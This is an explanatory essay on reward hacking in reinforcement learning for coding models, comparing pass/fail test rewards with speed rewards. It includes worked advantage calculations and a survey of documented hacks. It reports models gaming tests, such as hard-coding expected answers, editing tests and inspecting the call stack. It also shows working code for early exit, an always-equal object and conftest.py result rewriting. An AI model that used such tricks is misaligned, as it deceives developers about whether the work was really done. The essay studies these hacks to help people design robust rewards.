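# Whether pass/fail test rewards are really more robust than speed rewards

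## The two rewards and the claim about them

In reinforcement learning, a model attempts a task, a scoring rule gives the attempt a number called the reward, and training makes high-scoring behaviour more likely. Developers of large language models use this method to teach coding because a computer can run and score code without a human reader. *Fine-Tuning GPT-5 for GPU Kernel Generation* (Tehrani, Emara and colleagues, 2026) contrasts this automatic scoring with the older practice of scoring answers with a second model trained on human preferences. A program that compiles and tests code applies the same rule every time.

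A fixed rule can still have gaps that let a model get the reward without doing the task the designer intended, which is called reward hacking. Rewards for fast code are known among people who train coding models as easy to cheat, while rewards that depend only on whether the code passes its tests have a better reputation. Comparing the two takes some care because the speed reward also includes the test requirement.

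### From attempts to rewards

*Kevin* (Baronio, Marsella and colleagues, 2025) describes a typical training loop for a model that writes GPU kernels, small programs that run on a graphics processor and do the arithmetic of neural networks. In the simplest version, the model wrote 16 separate answers to each task. A program called a test harness ran each answer's code, checked it and computed a reward. Training then made the answers with rewards above the group's average more likely and the others less likely. Because training uses only the reward to judge an answer, it treats a careful solution and a trick with the same reward alike.

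The plainest reward for such a loop is the pass/fail reward:

R = C, where C is 1 if the code passes its tests and 0 if it does not.

*Rufus-Air* (2026), a published recipe for training an open model, uses a pass/fail test reward. The model issues shell commands in a sandbox, a sealed-off computing environment, to solve a software problem. When it stops, the harness copies the tests into the sandbox, runs them on the files as the model left them, and returns 1.0 if every test passes and 0.0 otherwise.

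The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives a minimal harness of this kind in about two dozen lines of Python. It writes the candidate code and the tests into a temporary folder, runs the tests, and returns 1.0 if the process ends with exit code 0, the conventional signal for success. C, the harness's measure of correctness, therefore rests on the exit code of a process that has just run the model's own code. The function also returns 0.0 if the run takes longer than three seconds, so even this pass/fail reward depends on time, though only as a threshold.

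For GPU kernels a threshold is too crude. Tehrani and colleagues point out that a correct kernel may be orders of magnitude slower than a good one, and speed is the whole reason for writing it. The usual task therefore supplies a slow reference program, written in the neural-network library PyTorch, and asks for a faster replacement. The harness compiles the new kernel, compares its output with the reference's on some test inputs, and then times it. The speedup is the reference program's running time divided by the new program's, so a speedup of 2 means half the time. Liu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Dr. Kernel*, use what is close to the standard speed reward:

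R = C + C × speedup.

Wrong code earns 0 however fast it runs. Correct code earns 2 if it only matches the reference and 3 if it runs twice as fast. *MusaCoder* (Cheng, Lu and colleagues, 2026) calls this kind of design "correctness-gated", so the pass/fail test inside a speed reward is its correctness gate.

The details vary considerably between training runs. Liu and colleagues cap the speedup at 3 so that a rare timing error cannot produce a very large reward. In *CUDA Agent*, Dai, Wu and colleagues (2026) replaced raw speedup with a stepped reward because raw speedup suffered from outliers and favoured kernels that were easy to accelerate. *AMDKernelVault* (2026) adds a small reward for code that compiles and a bonus that grows with the square of the speedup's logarithm, up to a limit. Tehrani and colleagues pass the summed reward through an S-shaped curve that never reaches 1.

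| Speed reward | Wrong code | Correct code, no faster than the baseline | Ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baronio and colleagues | 0 | 1.3 | none in the formula |
| Liu and colleagues | 0 | 2 | 4, at a speedup of 3 |
| *AMDKernelVault* | 0.4 if it compiles | 1.4 | 2.9, at a speedup of 4 |
| Tehrani and colleagues | 0 | about 0.55 | just under 1 |
| Dai and colleagues | −1 | 1 | 3, for beating two baselines by more than 5% |
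| Cheng and colleagues | −1 to just under 0 | 1 | 1 plus a capped bonus |

### What a speed reward inherits

All of these formulas include a pass/fail test, so any trick that makes C equal 1 for wrong code earns a speed reward as well as a pass/fail reward.

*KernelBench-Verified* (2026) gives a clear example. KernelBench is a benchmark of 250 tasks, each of which is to write a fast GPU kernel to replace reference code. One task concerns ReLU, a function that turns negative numbers into zero and leaves positive numbers unchanged, and the benchmark happened to test it only on positive numbers. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 wrote a kernel that returned its input unchanged, which was correct on every test. The harness recorded a 374-fold speedup, the highest in the benchmark.

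The flaw here is in the correctness check. A single negative number among the test inputs would have set C to 0, which would also have removed the reward for speedup. Under a pass/fail reward, the empty kernel and a kernel that does the computation both score 1, so training does not favor the shortcut. Under R = C + C × speedup with no cap, the empty kernel scores 375 and a kernel that does the computation at the reference's speed scores 2, so the speed term makes the flaw worth exploiting.

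A speed reward inherits the weaknesses of pass/fail tests, and it also depends on a clock, on how the harness starts and stops that clock, and on a reference program for comparison. A fault in any of these can inflate a speed reward but doesn't affect a plain pass/fail reward, except through any time limit it has.

### Two versions of the claim

The strong version of the claim is that speed rewards are fragile in a way that pass/fail rewards are not. *InferenceBench* (2026), a benchmark in which AI agents set up a server for a language model and try to make it run fast, gives the best argument for it. The main score is a speedup over a baseline "and is therefore unbounded", and the paper attributes the agents' gaming of the measurement to this. An agent can always gain more from a higher speedup, whereas a pass/fail reward cannot increase once the tests pass. The complementary belief about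 pass/fail rewards appears in VentureBeat's *DeepCoder delivers top coding performance in efficient 14B open model*. DeepCoder was rewarded only for code that passed all the sampled tests within a time limit, and according to the article this "prevents the model from learning tricks like printing memorized answers".

Both halves of the strong version are open to doubt. "Unbounded" describes a benchmark score better than the rewards people train on, since five of the six formulas in the table have a ceiling. Developers who train on pass/fail rewards also report trouble. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a practical guide to this kind of training, advises filtering the commands an agent may run, partly to stop it from "winning" by sabotaging the test setup. *LEGO-RL* (2026) reports that agents found shortcuts exposing grading information, after which its developers hid the repository's history during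 each attempt and moved the network controls out of the agent's reach. *Benchmarking Reward Hack Detection in Code Environments via Contrastive Analysis* (2026) describes rewards based on unit tests, small automatic checks of a program's parts, as susceptible to hacking unless someone designs safeguards into them. Supporting the strong version therefore requires evidence that speed rewards fail in a way pass/fail rewards don't, beyond the fact that models hack them.

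The weak version of the claim is that speed rewards are more fragile, other things equal, so adding one while keeping the same model, tasks and correctness tests increases hacking. The inheritance argument gives this version some initial support, but it is hard to test because the two kinds of training usually differ in more than the reward. Pass/fail training for coding agents mostly uses repair jobs in existing software, checked by the project's own test suite. Speed-reward training mostly uses GPU kernels, often checked by comparing their output with the reference on a handful of random inputs. Dai and colleagues use five inputs, as does *TritonRL* (Woo, Zhu and colleagues, 2025). If training on kernels leads to more hacking, the cause could be the speed reward, the weaker correctness check or the difficulty of writing kernels.

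The testimony people cite most often comes from researchers who train kernel-writing models, who agree that their field is prone to reward hacking. Liu and colleagues call it "particularly vulnerable to reward hacking", Woo and colleagues write of "a high susceptibility to reward hacking", and Baronio and colleagues call the problem "prevalent". These remarks are about the task, though, and the hacks given as examples often don't depend on timing. Woo and colleagues complain of models that call PyTorch's ready-made routines instead of writing a kernel, which they class as exploiting loopholes in unit tests. The simplest hack that Liu and colleagues describe is copying the reference program, which passes the correctness check and yields a speedup of about 1.0. Cheng and colleagues do list a trick against the timer, along with forbidden library calls and altered benchmark settings. The testimony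 is good evidence that kernel training needs safeguards against hacking, but much weaker evidence about the form of the reward, because the remarks don't compare a speed reward with a pass/fail reward on the same kernels.

### What "robust" might mean

People who call pass/fail rewards more robust may have any of three properties in mind, and a reward can have one without the others.

One meaning of "robust" is having few exploitable flaws. In this sense, the weak version of the claim is nearly true by construction, because a speed reward has every flaw of its gate and can add flaws in its timing. But this holds only when both rewards use the same gate. A pass/fail reward with careless tests may well have more flaws than a speed reward with careful ones.

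Another is that training does little to reinforce a flaw once the model has found it. A flaw may never matter if only one attempt in ten thousand finds it and exploiting it earns no more reward than honest work. Baronio and colleagues describe the opposite case. When a model is too weak to write correct kernels, the hacked ones are probably the only attempts with any positive reward. They get "disproportionately reinforced" because training strengthens each attempt according to its advantage, which is how far its reward lies above its group's average. This could happen without a speed term, since a pass/fail reward on a task the model cannot solve would also go only to hacked attempts.

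The last is that hacks are easy to detect and the flaw easy to repair. Speed rewards may do better here, because a false speedup can be implausibly large. One server submitted to InferenceBench reported 118 million tokens (word fragments) per second, which no real language model on one graphics processor could produce, yet it narrowly passed the benchmark's quality test for accuracy. Cheng and colleagues' harness treats anomalously large speedups as failures. A pass/fail reward gives no such warning, since a hacked solution and an honest one both score 1. Telling them apart requires knowing whether the task was really done, which may mean running tests hidden from the model. Khalifa, Khan and colleagues (2026) built the experiment in *Countdown-Code* around arithmetic puzzles for this reason, because the true answer is easy to check there, while in realistic coding work checking is often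 difficult or impossible. Speed rewards lose their advantage when a false speedup is small enough to be plausible, such as 1.3 times.

### Counting hacks

Much of the evidence consists of hack rates. A hack rate is the share of outputs in a given set that are hacks, so it means little unless the set is specified.

Suppose a model makes ten attempts at each of ten tasks. It tries a hack in 20 of the 100 attempts, and ten of those hacks succeed, spread across five tasks. Another 30 attempts pass honestly. The hack rate could correctly be reported as 20% of all attempts if failed hacks are included, or 10% if only successful ones are. It could also be reported as 25% of the 40 passing attempts, or as 50% of tasks, counting each task with at least one successful hack.

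If the model improves until 80 attempts pass honestly, with the same 20 tries at hacking, the hacking rate among passing attempts falls from 25% to 11%, while the rate among all attempts stays at 10%. Hard tasks therefore look worse than easy ones when the rate is calculated among passing attempts. The per-task rate rises with the number of attempts per task. If every attempt has an independent 10% chance of being a successful hack, the per-task rate is 10% with one attempt and 1 − 0.9¹⁰, or about 65%, with ten.

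Published rates differ in all these ways. *SOL-ExecBench* (2026), a benchmark for GPU kernels, flagged 589 submissions, or 14.5% of all attempts. The benchmark rejected the flagged kernels, so this rate counts hacks that received no reward. *CUDA-L1* (2025) reports that 82 of 250 kernels, or 32.8%, exploited a loophole in the timing, and these hacks were rewarded. KernelBench has 250 tasks, so this figure is probably a share of tasks, with one kernel for each. We therefore can't use these two rates to conclude that one system hacked more than the other.

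InferenceBench flagged 11 of 180 runs (6.1%). Many of the other runs had broken down or failed the quality test, and among the 128 that were either accepted or flagged, the share is 8.6%. Khalifa and colleagues count only successful hacks, since they define a hack as an attempt that passes the test without solving the puzzle. They also report each hacking method as a share of all hacks. For one model, 6.8% of hacks involved altering the puzzle's input numbers. Because 60.7% of that model's outputs were hacks, these made up about 4% of everything it produced.

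The hack rate also depends on what counts as a hack, and researchers disagree about that. Some models write a kernel for a trivial part of the computation and leave the computationally demanding part to PyTorch. Baronio and colleagues count this as reward hacking, while Liu and colleagues call it "lazy optimization" and treat it as a separate problem. In SOL-ExecBench, the most common exploit, at 6.4% of submissions, was doing the arithmetic at lower precision than the task specified and converting the result back. If the benchmark had allowed lower precision, its hack rate on the same submissions would have been about 8%.

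## What the reward formulas predict

Once a model produces a hack even occasionally, much of the difference between pass/fail and speed rewards follows from their formulas. It depends on how the hack's advantage compares with that of honest attempts at the same task.

The kernel-training runs discussed below use Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which scores each attempt against other attempts at the same task, or a close variant of it. In the standard form, which *CUDA-L1* uses,

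advantage = (reward − group mean) / group standard deviation.

The standard deviation measures how spread out the group's rewards are. Dividing by it puts every task on the same scale, so multiplying all the rewards in a group by ten would not change the result. The examples below use made-up groups of eight attempts.

### When the model can solve the task

Suppose five attempts pass legitimately with a speedup of 1.2, two fail, and one passes with a hack that fakes a speedup of 18. *CUDA-L1* reports that last figure from a loophole in KernelBench's timing code.

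Under a pass/fail reward, six attempts earn 1 and two earn 0. The mean is 0.75 and the standard deviation is 0.433, so every passing attempt, including the hack, has an advantage of 0.25 / 0.433, or +0.58, and each failure has −1.73.

Under R = C + C × speedup, the honest passes earn 2.2, the hack earns 19 and the failures earn 0. The mean is now 3.75, which is more than any honest attempt earned. The hack therefore gets an advantage of +2.61, while each honest pass gets −0.27, so training makes the hack much more likely and correct, faster code less likely.

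A larger fake speedup would barely raise the hack's advantage. In a group of n attempts, no advantage can exceed √(n − 1), which is 2.65 for a group of eight, and a speedup of 18 already brings the hack almost to that limit. The harm from a very large fake speedup is that it shrinks the gap between the other attempts' advantages. If the hack had the 374-fold speedup of the empty ReLU kernel, honest passes would get an advantage of −0.37 and failures −0.39, so that group's advantages would barely distinguish working code from broken code, which is most of what the model needs to learn.

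The pass/fail reward also strengthens the hack, but no more than it strengthens honest passes. In an idealised model in which equal advantages produce equal growth, the ratio stays at one hack to five honest passes while the failures disappear, so the hack's share of attempts rises from one in eight to one in six. Every attempt then earns 1, every advantage is zero, and training on this task stops with the hack still present.

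### When the model cannot solve the task

Now suppose that seven attempts fail and the eighth is a hack. Under both the pass/fail and the speed reward, the hack's advantage is +2.65 and each failure's is −0.38. The failures all earn zero, so dividing by the spread cancels the size of the hack's reward. The weak model that Baronio and colleagues describe is in this situation, where the choice of reward makes no difference.

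That equality depends on the division, which several kernel-training runs leave out. Liu and colleagues, Woo and colleagues and *AMDKernelVault* only subtract an average. Without the division, the lone hack's advantage is 0.875 under pass/fail, 3.5 under a speed reward with the speedup capped at 3, and 16.6 under an uncapped speed reward.

Part of that gap comes only from the units, since a developer can offset larger rewards with smaller training steps. It is fairer to compare the lone hack with a lone honest pass on another hard task. Under pass/fail, both get the same push. Under the uncapped speed reward, the hack gets 19 / 2.2, or 8.6, times as much push as the honest pass, and with the cap it still gets 1.8 times as much. So when training skips the division, a speed reward favours hacks on unsolvable tasks too.

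Liu and colleagues compare each attempt with the average of the *other* attempts, because a rare success included in the average raises it and so reduces its own advantage. They argue that this change gives rare successes on hard tasks a larger learning signal. The same arithmetic applies to a rare hack, whose advantage equals its entire reward when it appears alongside seven failures.

### Hacks that save no time

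The results so far assume that the hack looks fast, but many kernel hacks don't. Copying the reference code earns a reward of 2, while an honest kernel with a speedup of 1.2 earns 2.2. If this hack replaces the fake 18 in the solvable group, its advantage is +0.40 and the honest passes get +0.61. A pass/fail reward would give both +0.58, so the speed reward is more robust against this kind of hack.

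The protection fails if the honest kernels are slower than the reference. With an honest speedup of 0.7, copying the reference gets +0.90 and honest work only +0.51. Models are often in this position at the start of training. In the baseline tests in *CUDA-L1*, DeepSeek-R1, a general reasoning model without kernel training, wrote correct code for 179 of KernelBench's 250 tasks but beat the reference by more than 1% on only 18. For most of the remaining tasks, copying the reference would have earned at least about as much reward as the model's real attempt.

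The shape of the speed term also matters. *AMDKernelVault* adds a bonus of 0.375 × (log₂ speedup)², which is nearly flat around a speedup of 1. An honest kernel with a speedup of 1.2 gets a total reward of 1.426, and a copied reference gets 1.4. The 2% difference gives the model little reason to write a faster kernel instead of copying the reference.

### What a cap changes

The obvious remedy for a fake 18x speedup is to stop rewarding speedups that large. The four kernel projects each do this differently.

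Liu and colleagues chose their cap of 3 partly because models rarely exceed it on these tasks. The logarithmic bonus in *AMDKernelVault* stops growing at a speedup of 4. Woo and colleagues use a cap of 2 to keep extreme values from destabilising training. They also apply the speed reward to the text in which the model plans its kernel, and reward the code itself only for being valid and correct. The extra reward for a fake speedup therefore goes to the plan, and the code that carries out the hack gets the same reinforcement as legitimate code.

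*CUDA-L1* uses speedup alone as its reward. Its formula subtracts the mean speedup, divides by the standard deviation, and clips the result at 1.5. The limit is therefore 1.5 standard deviations, which could correspond to almost any speedup. The paper nevertheless justifies the limit on the grounds that a 1.5-fold speedup is already a significant gain.

The table applies each rule to the solvable group above, which has five honest passes at 1.2, two failures and a fake 18. Every row divides by the standard deviation so that the results are comparable, although the three middle designs omit that step in training.

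| Reward | Hack | Honest pass | Failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pass/fail | +0.58 | +0.58 | −1.73 |
| C + C × speedup, no cap | +2.61 | −0.27 | −0.64 |
| Liu and colleagues | +1.73 | +0.26 | −1.53 |
| Woo and colleagues, planning words only | +1.58 | +0.32 | −1.58 |
| *AMDKernelVault*, if the failures compile | +2.12 | +0.10 | −1.31 |
| *CUDA-L1*, after clipping | +1.50 | −0.32 | −0.53 |

Capping the speedup itself puts the reward for honest work back above the average, but training still reinforces the hack several times as strongly. The cap therefore reduces the preference for hacking without removing it.

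Clipping after the division does less because the fake speedup has already raised the mean above the honest attempts' scores, and trimming the hack's score does not raise theirs. *CUDA-L1* describes normalising rewards within each group in addition to this smoothing. If both steps use the group's mean and spread, the normalisation undoes most of the smoothing and returns the hack's score to +2.62.

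Under the standard advantage formula, a cap above the honest speedup does nothing on tasks that the model has mastered. The cap helps in the table because the two failures, at zero, keep the rewards spread out. Suppose there are no failures, seven honest kernels score 2.2, and the hack scores 4 with the cap or 19 without it. The hack's advantage is +2.65 in both cases, because the group again contains only two different rewards, and dividing by the standard deviation cancels the distance between them. If training only subtracts the mean, the cap cuts the hack's advantage from 14.7 to 1.6. The three projects that cap the speed term directly are also the three that skip the division, so their caps do work on mastered tasks.

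Caps can under-reward legitimate speedups, because some are very large. One KernelBench task multiplies a diagonal matrix, which is zero everywhere off its diagonal, by a second matrix. The reference performs the full multiplication, and *CUDA-L1* found a 64-fold speedup by scaling each row instead. With a cap at 3, this speedup would receive no more reward than competent tuning. Caps also fail to stop small fake speedups. A hack that reports a speedup of 1.3 when legitimate kernels reach 1.2 stays below every cap in use and still receives a slightly higher reward.

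### Timing noise

A speed reward also varies without any cheating. *CUDA-L1* reports that the running time of identical code varies significantly and that the resulting noise is particularly harmful to training stability.

Small measurement errors can matter because the standard advantage formula divides by the standard deviation of the group's rewards. Suppose all eight attempts are the same honest kernel, and the harness measures seven of them at 1.20 and one, by luck, at 1.25. The lucky attempt gets an advantage of +2.65, as much as the lone hack on the unsolvable task. Under a pass/fail reward, all eight would earn 1 and the model would learn nothing from the group, which is the right outcome. Without the division, the lucky attempt's advantage would be only 0.04. *AMDKernelVault* gives the division's potential to amplify small reward differences as one reason for leaving it out.

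Dropping the division therefore makes ordinary noise nearly harmless, but it lets a very large fake count in proportion to its size, so a cap matters more in runs without the division.

Trustworthy timing takes a lot of work, as the precautions in *CUDA-L1* show. Each candidate ran on a dedicated graphics processor for 30 minutes, alternating with the reference in random order for tens of thousands of rounds or more. The harness sorted the measurements into seven batches, discarded evaluations whose batches differed too much, and took the median of the batch averages. It then rounded the speedup towards 1, so that 1.118 became 1.11. Woo and colleagues, by comparison, average ten runs.

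Even so, spurious large speedups occasionally appeared in *CUDA-L1*. Its harness repeated any speedup measurement above 3, or above twice the previous record, on a second processor of the same type, and accepted it only if the two results differed by less than 10%. This check should catch most random errors, which are unlikely to recur on another machine, but it is poor at catching hacks, because code that exploits a flaw in the timer will also work on an identical timer.

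Noise of this sort is as likely to help a slow honest kernel as to hurt it, so it does not in itself favour hacks, and over many groups the errors should largely average out. It mostly harms the quality of training. It may also help hacks indirectly, because a developer who expects strange timings may mistake a hack's implausible speedup for another glitch.

Chance can also affect pass/fail results. A program that runs close to a time limit can fail because of it, and tests on random inputs can miss a bug. A kernel that gives wrong answers on 1% of inputs has a 95% chance of passing five random tests, but only about one chance in 23,000 of passing 1,000. *CUDA-L1* found five tests insufficient and used 1,000.

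### Rare hacks with very large rewards

The groups of eight show a single training step. A different calculation shows where training would lead if it ran long enough, and it gives the best theoretical reason to worry about rewards with no upper limit.

Many training runs, including *CUDA-L1*, subtract a penalty from the reward as the model drifts away from its starting point. The usual measure of drift is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which compares the probabilities that the old and new models give to the same outputs. If β is the weight of the penalty, the model with the highest average reward after the penalty has a known form. For two possible answers to the same task, training multiplies the starting odds of the hack against the honest answer by

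exp((reward of hack − reward of honest answer) / β).

Suppose the untrained model produces one hack for every million honest solutions, and β is 1. Under a pass/fail reward, hacks and honest solutions earn the same reward, so the multiplier is 1 and the odds stay at one in a million. Under a speed reward, if the hack has a speedup of 3 and honest work has 1.2, the multiplier is about 6 and hacks remain negligible. If the hack's speedup is 18 instead, the multiplier is about 20 million and hacks outnumber honest solutions by about twenty to one.

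The cap looks excellent in this example only because the penalty is heavy. At β = 0.1, the odds of even the capped hack increase by a factor of 66 million. With a weak penalty, a cap delays the hack's spread but doesn't prevent it. Equal rewards avoid this problem because the difference between them is zero, and dividing zero by a small β still gives zero.

Larger errors in the reward are normally rarer in the starting model's output. The same formula shows that the penalty can limit their effect if their frequency falls quickly enough as they get larger. Errors are called heavy-tailed if their frequency falls more slowly than any exponential curve. No value of β is then large enough, because for any penalty, some errors are big enough to outweigh it. Any cap on the reward removes this particular danger, and a pass/fail reward never has it because its error can't exceed 1.

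It is much less clear that faked speedups have such a tail. Fakes of 18 and 374 are far above 1.42, the median speedup that *CUDA-L1* finally achieved, but a few striking cases are weak evidence of how often the larger ones occur. The formula also describes training on raw rewards, carried through to the end. Dividing by the group's standard deviation changes the training objective, and actual runs stop far earlier. The result is best read as a reason to avoid uncapped speed rewards, and it is little help in predicting how much hacking a capped one will produce.

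### Assumptions behind the predictions

All of these calculations start with a hack that the model already produces. Soubki, Tan and Cranmer (2026), in *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training*, give the general rule. They show that the change in how common a trait is, over one training step, equals the covariance between the trait and the factor by which training multiplies each output's probability. Evolutionary biologists know this as the Price equation. If the trait is hacking and p is the current share of outputs that are hacks, it becomes

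change in p = p × (1 − p) × (average factor for hacks − average factor for everything else).

The reward affects only the last bracket. If p is zero, the hack rate doesn't change, however much a hack would have earned. If p is 1%, a given difference between the factors changes the hack rate only 1/25 as much as it would at 50%, so hacking should grow slowly at first and then quickly. Chance also matters early on. A hack that turns up once in 10,000 attempts appears in about one of every 1,250 groups of eight, and until it appears, there is no hack for the two rewards to score differently.

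Soubki and colleagues first tested the rule on a toy model that chose among 16 actions for each of 512 prompts. Although the reward depended only on a hidden quality of each action, a trait correlated with that quality also spread, and a trait correlated with its absence declined. They then trained a language model with half a billion parameters on arithmetic questions with eight answer choices each. Each prompt included a suggested answer, which was right anywhere from 10% to 90% of the time, and only correct answers earned a reward. The equation closely tracked the change in how strongly wrong suggestions swayed the model.

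The close match is weaker support than it may seem, because the equation is true by definition and the test used probabilities from both before and after each update. The experiment mainly confirms that a sample of outputs is enough to estimate the equation's terms. The equation can't forecast a hack rate before training. The toy model is more useful here because it shows training spreading a trait that isn't part of the reward.

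Nobody can yet calculate the bracketed term for a real model from a reward formula. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026) objects that discussion of which traits spread in training relies mostly on qualitative arguments, and proposes a framework for measuring the pressures behind those traits. The claim that speed rewards lead to hacks is one such argument. The worked groups make it more precise, but their results hold only if the hack passes the correctness gate and its measured speedup exceeds what honest attempts achieve.

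They also treat each task as if the model learned it separately, which is probably the least realistic assumption. The model uses one set of parameters for every task, so a habit that training reinforces at +2.65 on tasks it can't solve may carry over to tasks it can solve, where a pass/fail reward would do nothing to remove it. If that happens often, the proportion of impossible tasks in the training set could matter more than whether the reward includes a speed term. Pass/fail training on very hard problems could then produce more hacking than speed training on easy ones.

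## Documented hacks of pass/fail tests

Developers of coding models have published many examples of hacks under pass/fail rewards, and a toy test file shows how they work. Suppose the task is to write a function that returns the median of a list, and the tests are these:

```python
from solution import median

def test_odd():
    assert median([3, 1, 2]) == 2

def test_even():
    assert median([4, 1, 3, 2]) == 2.5
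```

The harness runs pytest, a Python testing program, which loads the model's file, `solution.py`, and calls both test functions. If both assertions hold, the process exits with code 0 and the harness gives a reward of 1. If either assertion fails, the process exits with a different code and the reward is 0.

### Returning the expected answers

The simplest hack is a function that recognises the test inputs:

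```python
def median(xs):
    if xs == [3, 1, 2]:
        return 2
    if xs == [4, 1, 3, 2]:
        return 2.5
```

Both assertions hold, so the reward is 1, even though the function returns nothing for any other list. Developers call this special-casing or hard-coding. It works only if the model has access to the test inputs, and hidden tests with other inputs expose it.

The clearest case from real training is Claude 3.7 Sonnet, a 2025 model. Anthropic reports in the model's system card, a safety document, that Claude sometimes returned the expected test values directly or edited the tests to match its code's output, usually after several attempts at a general solution had failed. Anthropic attributes this behaviour to reward hacking during reinforcement learning. Its automated classifiers found the behaviour in training transcripts, but user testing had missed it because it was rare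 in normal use.

Anthropic doesn't publish its reward formulas, but returning the values a test expects increases a model's reward only when tests determine that reward. This one case therefore refutes the strong claim that pass/fail rewards lack the fragility of speed rewards. It also casts doubt on VentureBeat's claim that DeepCoder's reward kept the model from learning to print memorized answers.

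Anthropic investigated such hacks more closely while training its next models, Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4. In one example, a test expected a parsed expression to have size 10 when one of the inputs was a pair of spaces. Opus 4 could not derive that number, so it added a branch that returned 10 for two spaces and commented, "This is clearly a hack." In another, a test required the code to reject the version number 2.3.4.5, which Opus 4 had concluded was valid. The model's code inspected the call stack, the list of functions currently running, to find out which test was calling it.

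If Opus 4 was right about that test, no honest solution could have passed it, and a hack was the only way to earn a reward, as in the earlier example of an unsolvable task. This may be common on the hardest tasks. In *The Verification Horizon* (2026), Alibaba's Qwen team used an automated judge to look for repair tasks with unclear instructions or tests that didn't match the instructions. These flaws were much more common among tasks a model never solved than among tasks it often solved.

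*MiMo-V2.6* (2026), Xiaomi's report on training a family of models, describes behavior milder than special-casing. It compares models trained on test results alone with models for which a second model also graded the quality of passing code. The models trained on test results alone increasingly wrote code that suppressed error messages, relaxed input checks or changed configuration for the evaluation. Xiaomi attributes this to pressure to pass more tests. Some of that code may have solved the task, so whether it counts as hacking depends on how strictly one reads the instructions.

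### Ending the test run early

A model can also pass without knowing anything about the tests:

```python
import os
os._exit(0)
```

Pytest must load `solution.py` before it can run a test, and loading the file executes these lines. They stop the process with exit code 0 before any assertion runs, and the harness gives a reward of 1. The textbook harness described earlier has this weakness.

Hu, Ghahremani and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking as a Transmissible Strategy in Multi-Agent Coding Systems*, trained four open models on programming-contest problems with a test harness that could be hacked by exiting early. Two of the models, Gemma-3-12B and Llama-3.1-8B, came to favour this hack. The researchers had first taught the models about it by training them on synthetic documents about the testing environment. In another version of the experiment, they described the hacks in the prompt.

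This design follows Anthropic's *Natural emergent misalignment from reward hacking in production RL* (MacDiarmid, Wright and colleagues, 2025). According to Hu and colleagues, the paper showed that reinforcement learning can bring out hacks from a model's prior knowledge of the testing environment. It is weaker evidence of what models discover for themselves than the system cards are.

A model may well pick up the taught knowledge in ordinary training by reading pytest's documentation. These experiments show that a pass/fail reward strengthens premature exit once a model knows about it, but they don't show how often a model would think of it unaided. The Qwen models in the same experiment also hard-coded test answers, which was not one of the three hacks the researchers had set out to study.

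### Editing the tests

Suppose the model's function sorts the list and returns the middle element, or the second of the two middle elements if the length is even. It gives 2 for the first test, which is correct, but 3 for the second. To pass, the model can fix the function, change 2.5 to 3 in the test file, or delete `test_even`. Deleting both tests doesn't work, because pytest returns exit code 5 when it finds no tests.

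This hack earns a reward only if the harness runs the copy of the tests that the model could edit. The *Rufus-Air* harness copies its tests into the sandbox after the model stops, which would overwrite the change. *Maco-RL* (2026), a report on training agents for software and office tasks, describes a similar defence, where the harness isolates the protected test files and restores them before scoring.

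Claude 3.7 Sonnet is the clearest example of a model that edited tests without being told to. Anthropic's system card classifies the edits as a form of special-casing and attributes special-casing as a whole to training, but it gives no separate figure for the edits.

### Overriding the comparison or the report

The assertions in the toy file depend on Python's `==` operator, and an object can define for itself what `==` means:

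```python
class Same:
    def __eq__(self, other):
        return True

def median(xs):
    return Same()
```

The `median` function returns an object whose comparison method always returns True. Python calls that method to evaluate `median([3, 1, 2]) == 2`, so both of the test's assertions pass even though the function never returns a number.

A model can let the assertions fail and then change the reported result. Programmers normally put shared set-up code in a file named `conftest.py`, which pytest loads automatically from the test folder. A few lines in that file can change each "failed" to "passed" before pytest counts the results and chooses its exit code.

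These were the other two hacks in Hu and colleagues' experiment, and Qwen2.5-Coder-14B came to favour the `conftest.py` version. The researchers counted code as a confirmed hack only if a scan found one of the three mechanisms in it and it passed the ordinary harness but failed a stricter one. The stricter harness calls the function directly, without pytest, and compares the answers as text. A premature exit then returns no answer, and an always-equal object doesn't match text such as "2.5". Hard-coded answers still pass, because both harnesses use the same inputs.

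Claude Opus 4 produced a hack that resembles the always-equal object but that Anthropic had not taught it. The task was to return an object that lays out text on a screen, and the model concluded that one test contradicted the instructions. It wrote a special version of the object, named `TestCompatibleCanvas`, whose content method returned the output needed to pass that test.

### Counts from one training set

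Most of these reports give examples without frequencies, but the Qwen team had an automated reviewer classify what its model Qwen-Turbo did in attempts at its software-repair training tasks. *The Verification Horizon* calls the listed behaviours "hacking-susceptible" because some can occur in honest work. A single attempt can involve more than one of these behaviours.

| Behaviour | Share of attempts | Pass rate when it occurred |
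|---|---|---|
| Overfitting to visible tests | 30.0% | 51.6% |
| Searching the repository's history | 21.1% | 56.6% |
| Writing the patch around the evaluator | 8.8% | 56.4% |
| Tampering with the test harness | 8.3% | 41.5% |
| Looking up the fix elsewhere | 7.0% | 61.7% |
| Retrieving a copy of the solution | 4.3% | 72.3% |
| Tampering with the tests' expected results | 3.7% | 47.3% |
| All attempts | 100% | 60.0% |

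Attempts that tampered with the expected results passed less often than average. Multiplying the two columns shows that about 1.7% of all attempts both tampered and passed. If the reviewer caught every case of tampering, successful hacks of this kind make up at most that share.

The Qwen team credits its earlier hardening of the environments for the low pass rates. The rates may also be low because Qwen-Turbo tampers mostly on tasks it finds hard. Anthropic found that Claude 3.7 Sonnet turned to special-casing after honest attempts had failed, and Qwen-Turbo may do the same. If so, a pass rate of 47% could be much higher than it would have achieved honestly on those tasks. Only the two ways of obtaining an existing fix had above-average pass rates.

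### Recovering the known fix

Most training tasks for software repair come from bugs that somebody has already fixed. For example, `median` might belong to a public library whose maintainers fixed its handling of even-length lists last year. To create the training task, a developer restores the version of the library from before the fix, gives the model the bug report, and uses the maintainers' tests for the reward. A model that finds the maintainers' fix can copy it and earn a reward of 1.

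If a model copies a correct fix that someone else wrote, hidden tests can't expose the hack. Copying counts as a hack because the task was to work out the repair, and a model rewarded for copying may learn little about repairing bugs that nobody has fixed. A developer has to examine how the model got its answer to detect it.

The fix is often already on the same disk. Git, the standard program for tracking changes to software, stores each version as a commit and uses branches as named pointers to commits. *Coding or Cheating?* (Gui, 2026) explains that rewinding a repository moves the pointer but leaves the later commits in storage until a clean-up removes them. Until then, the command `git show` can print the fix.

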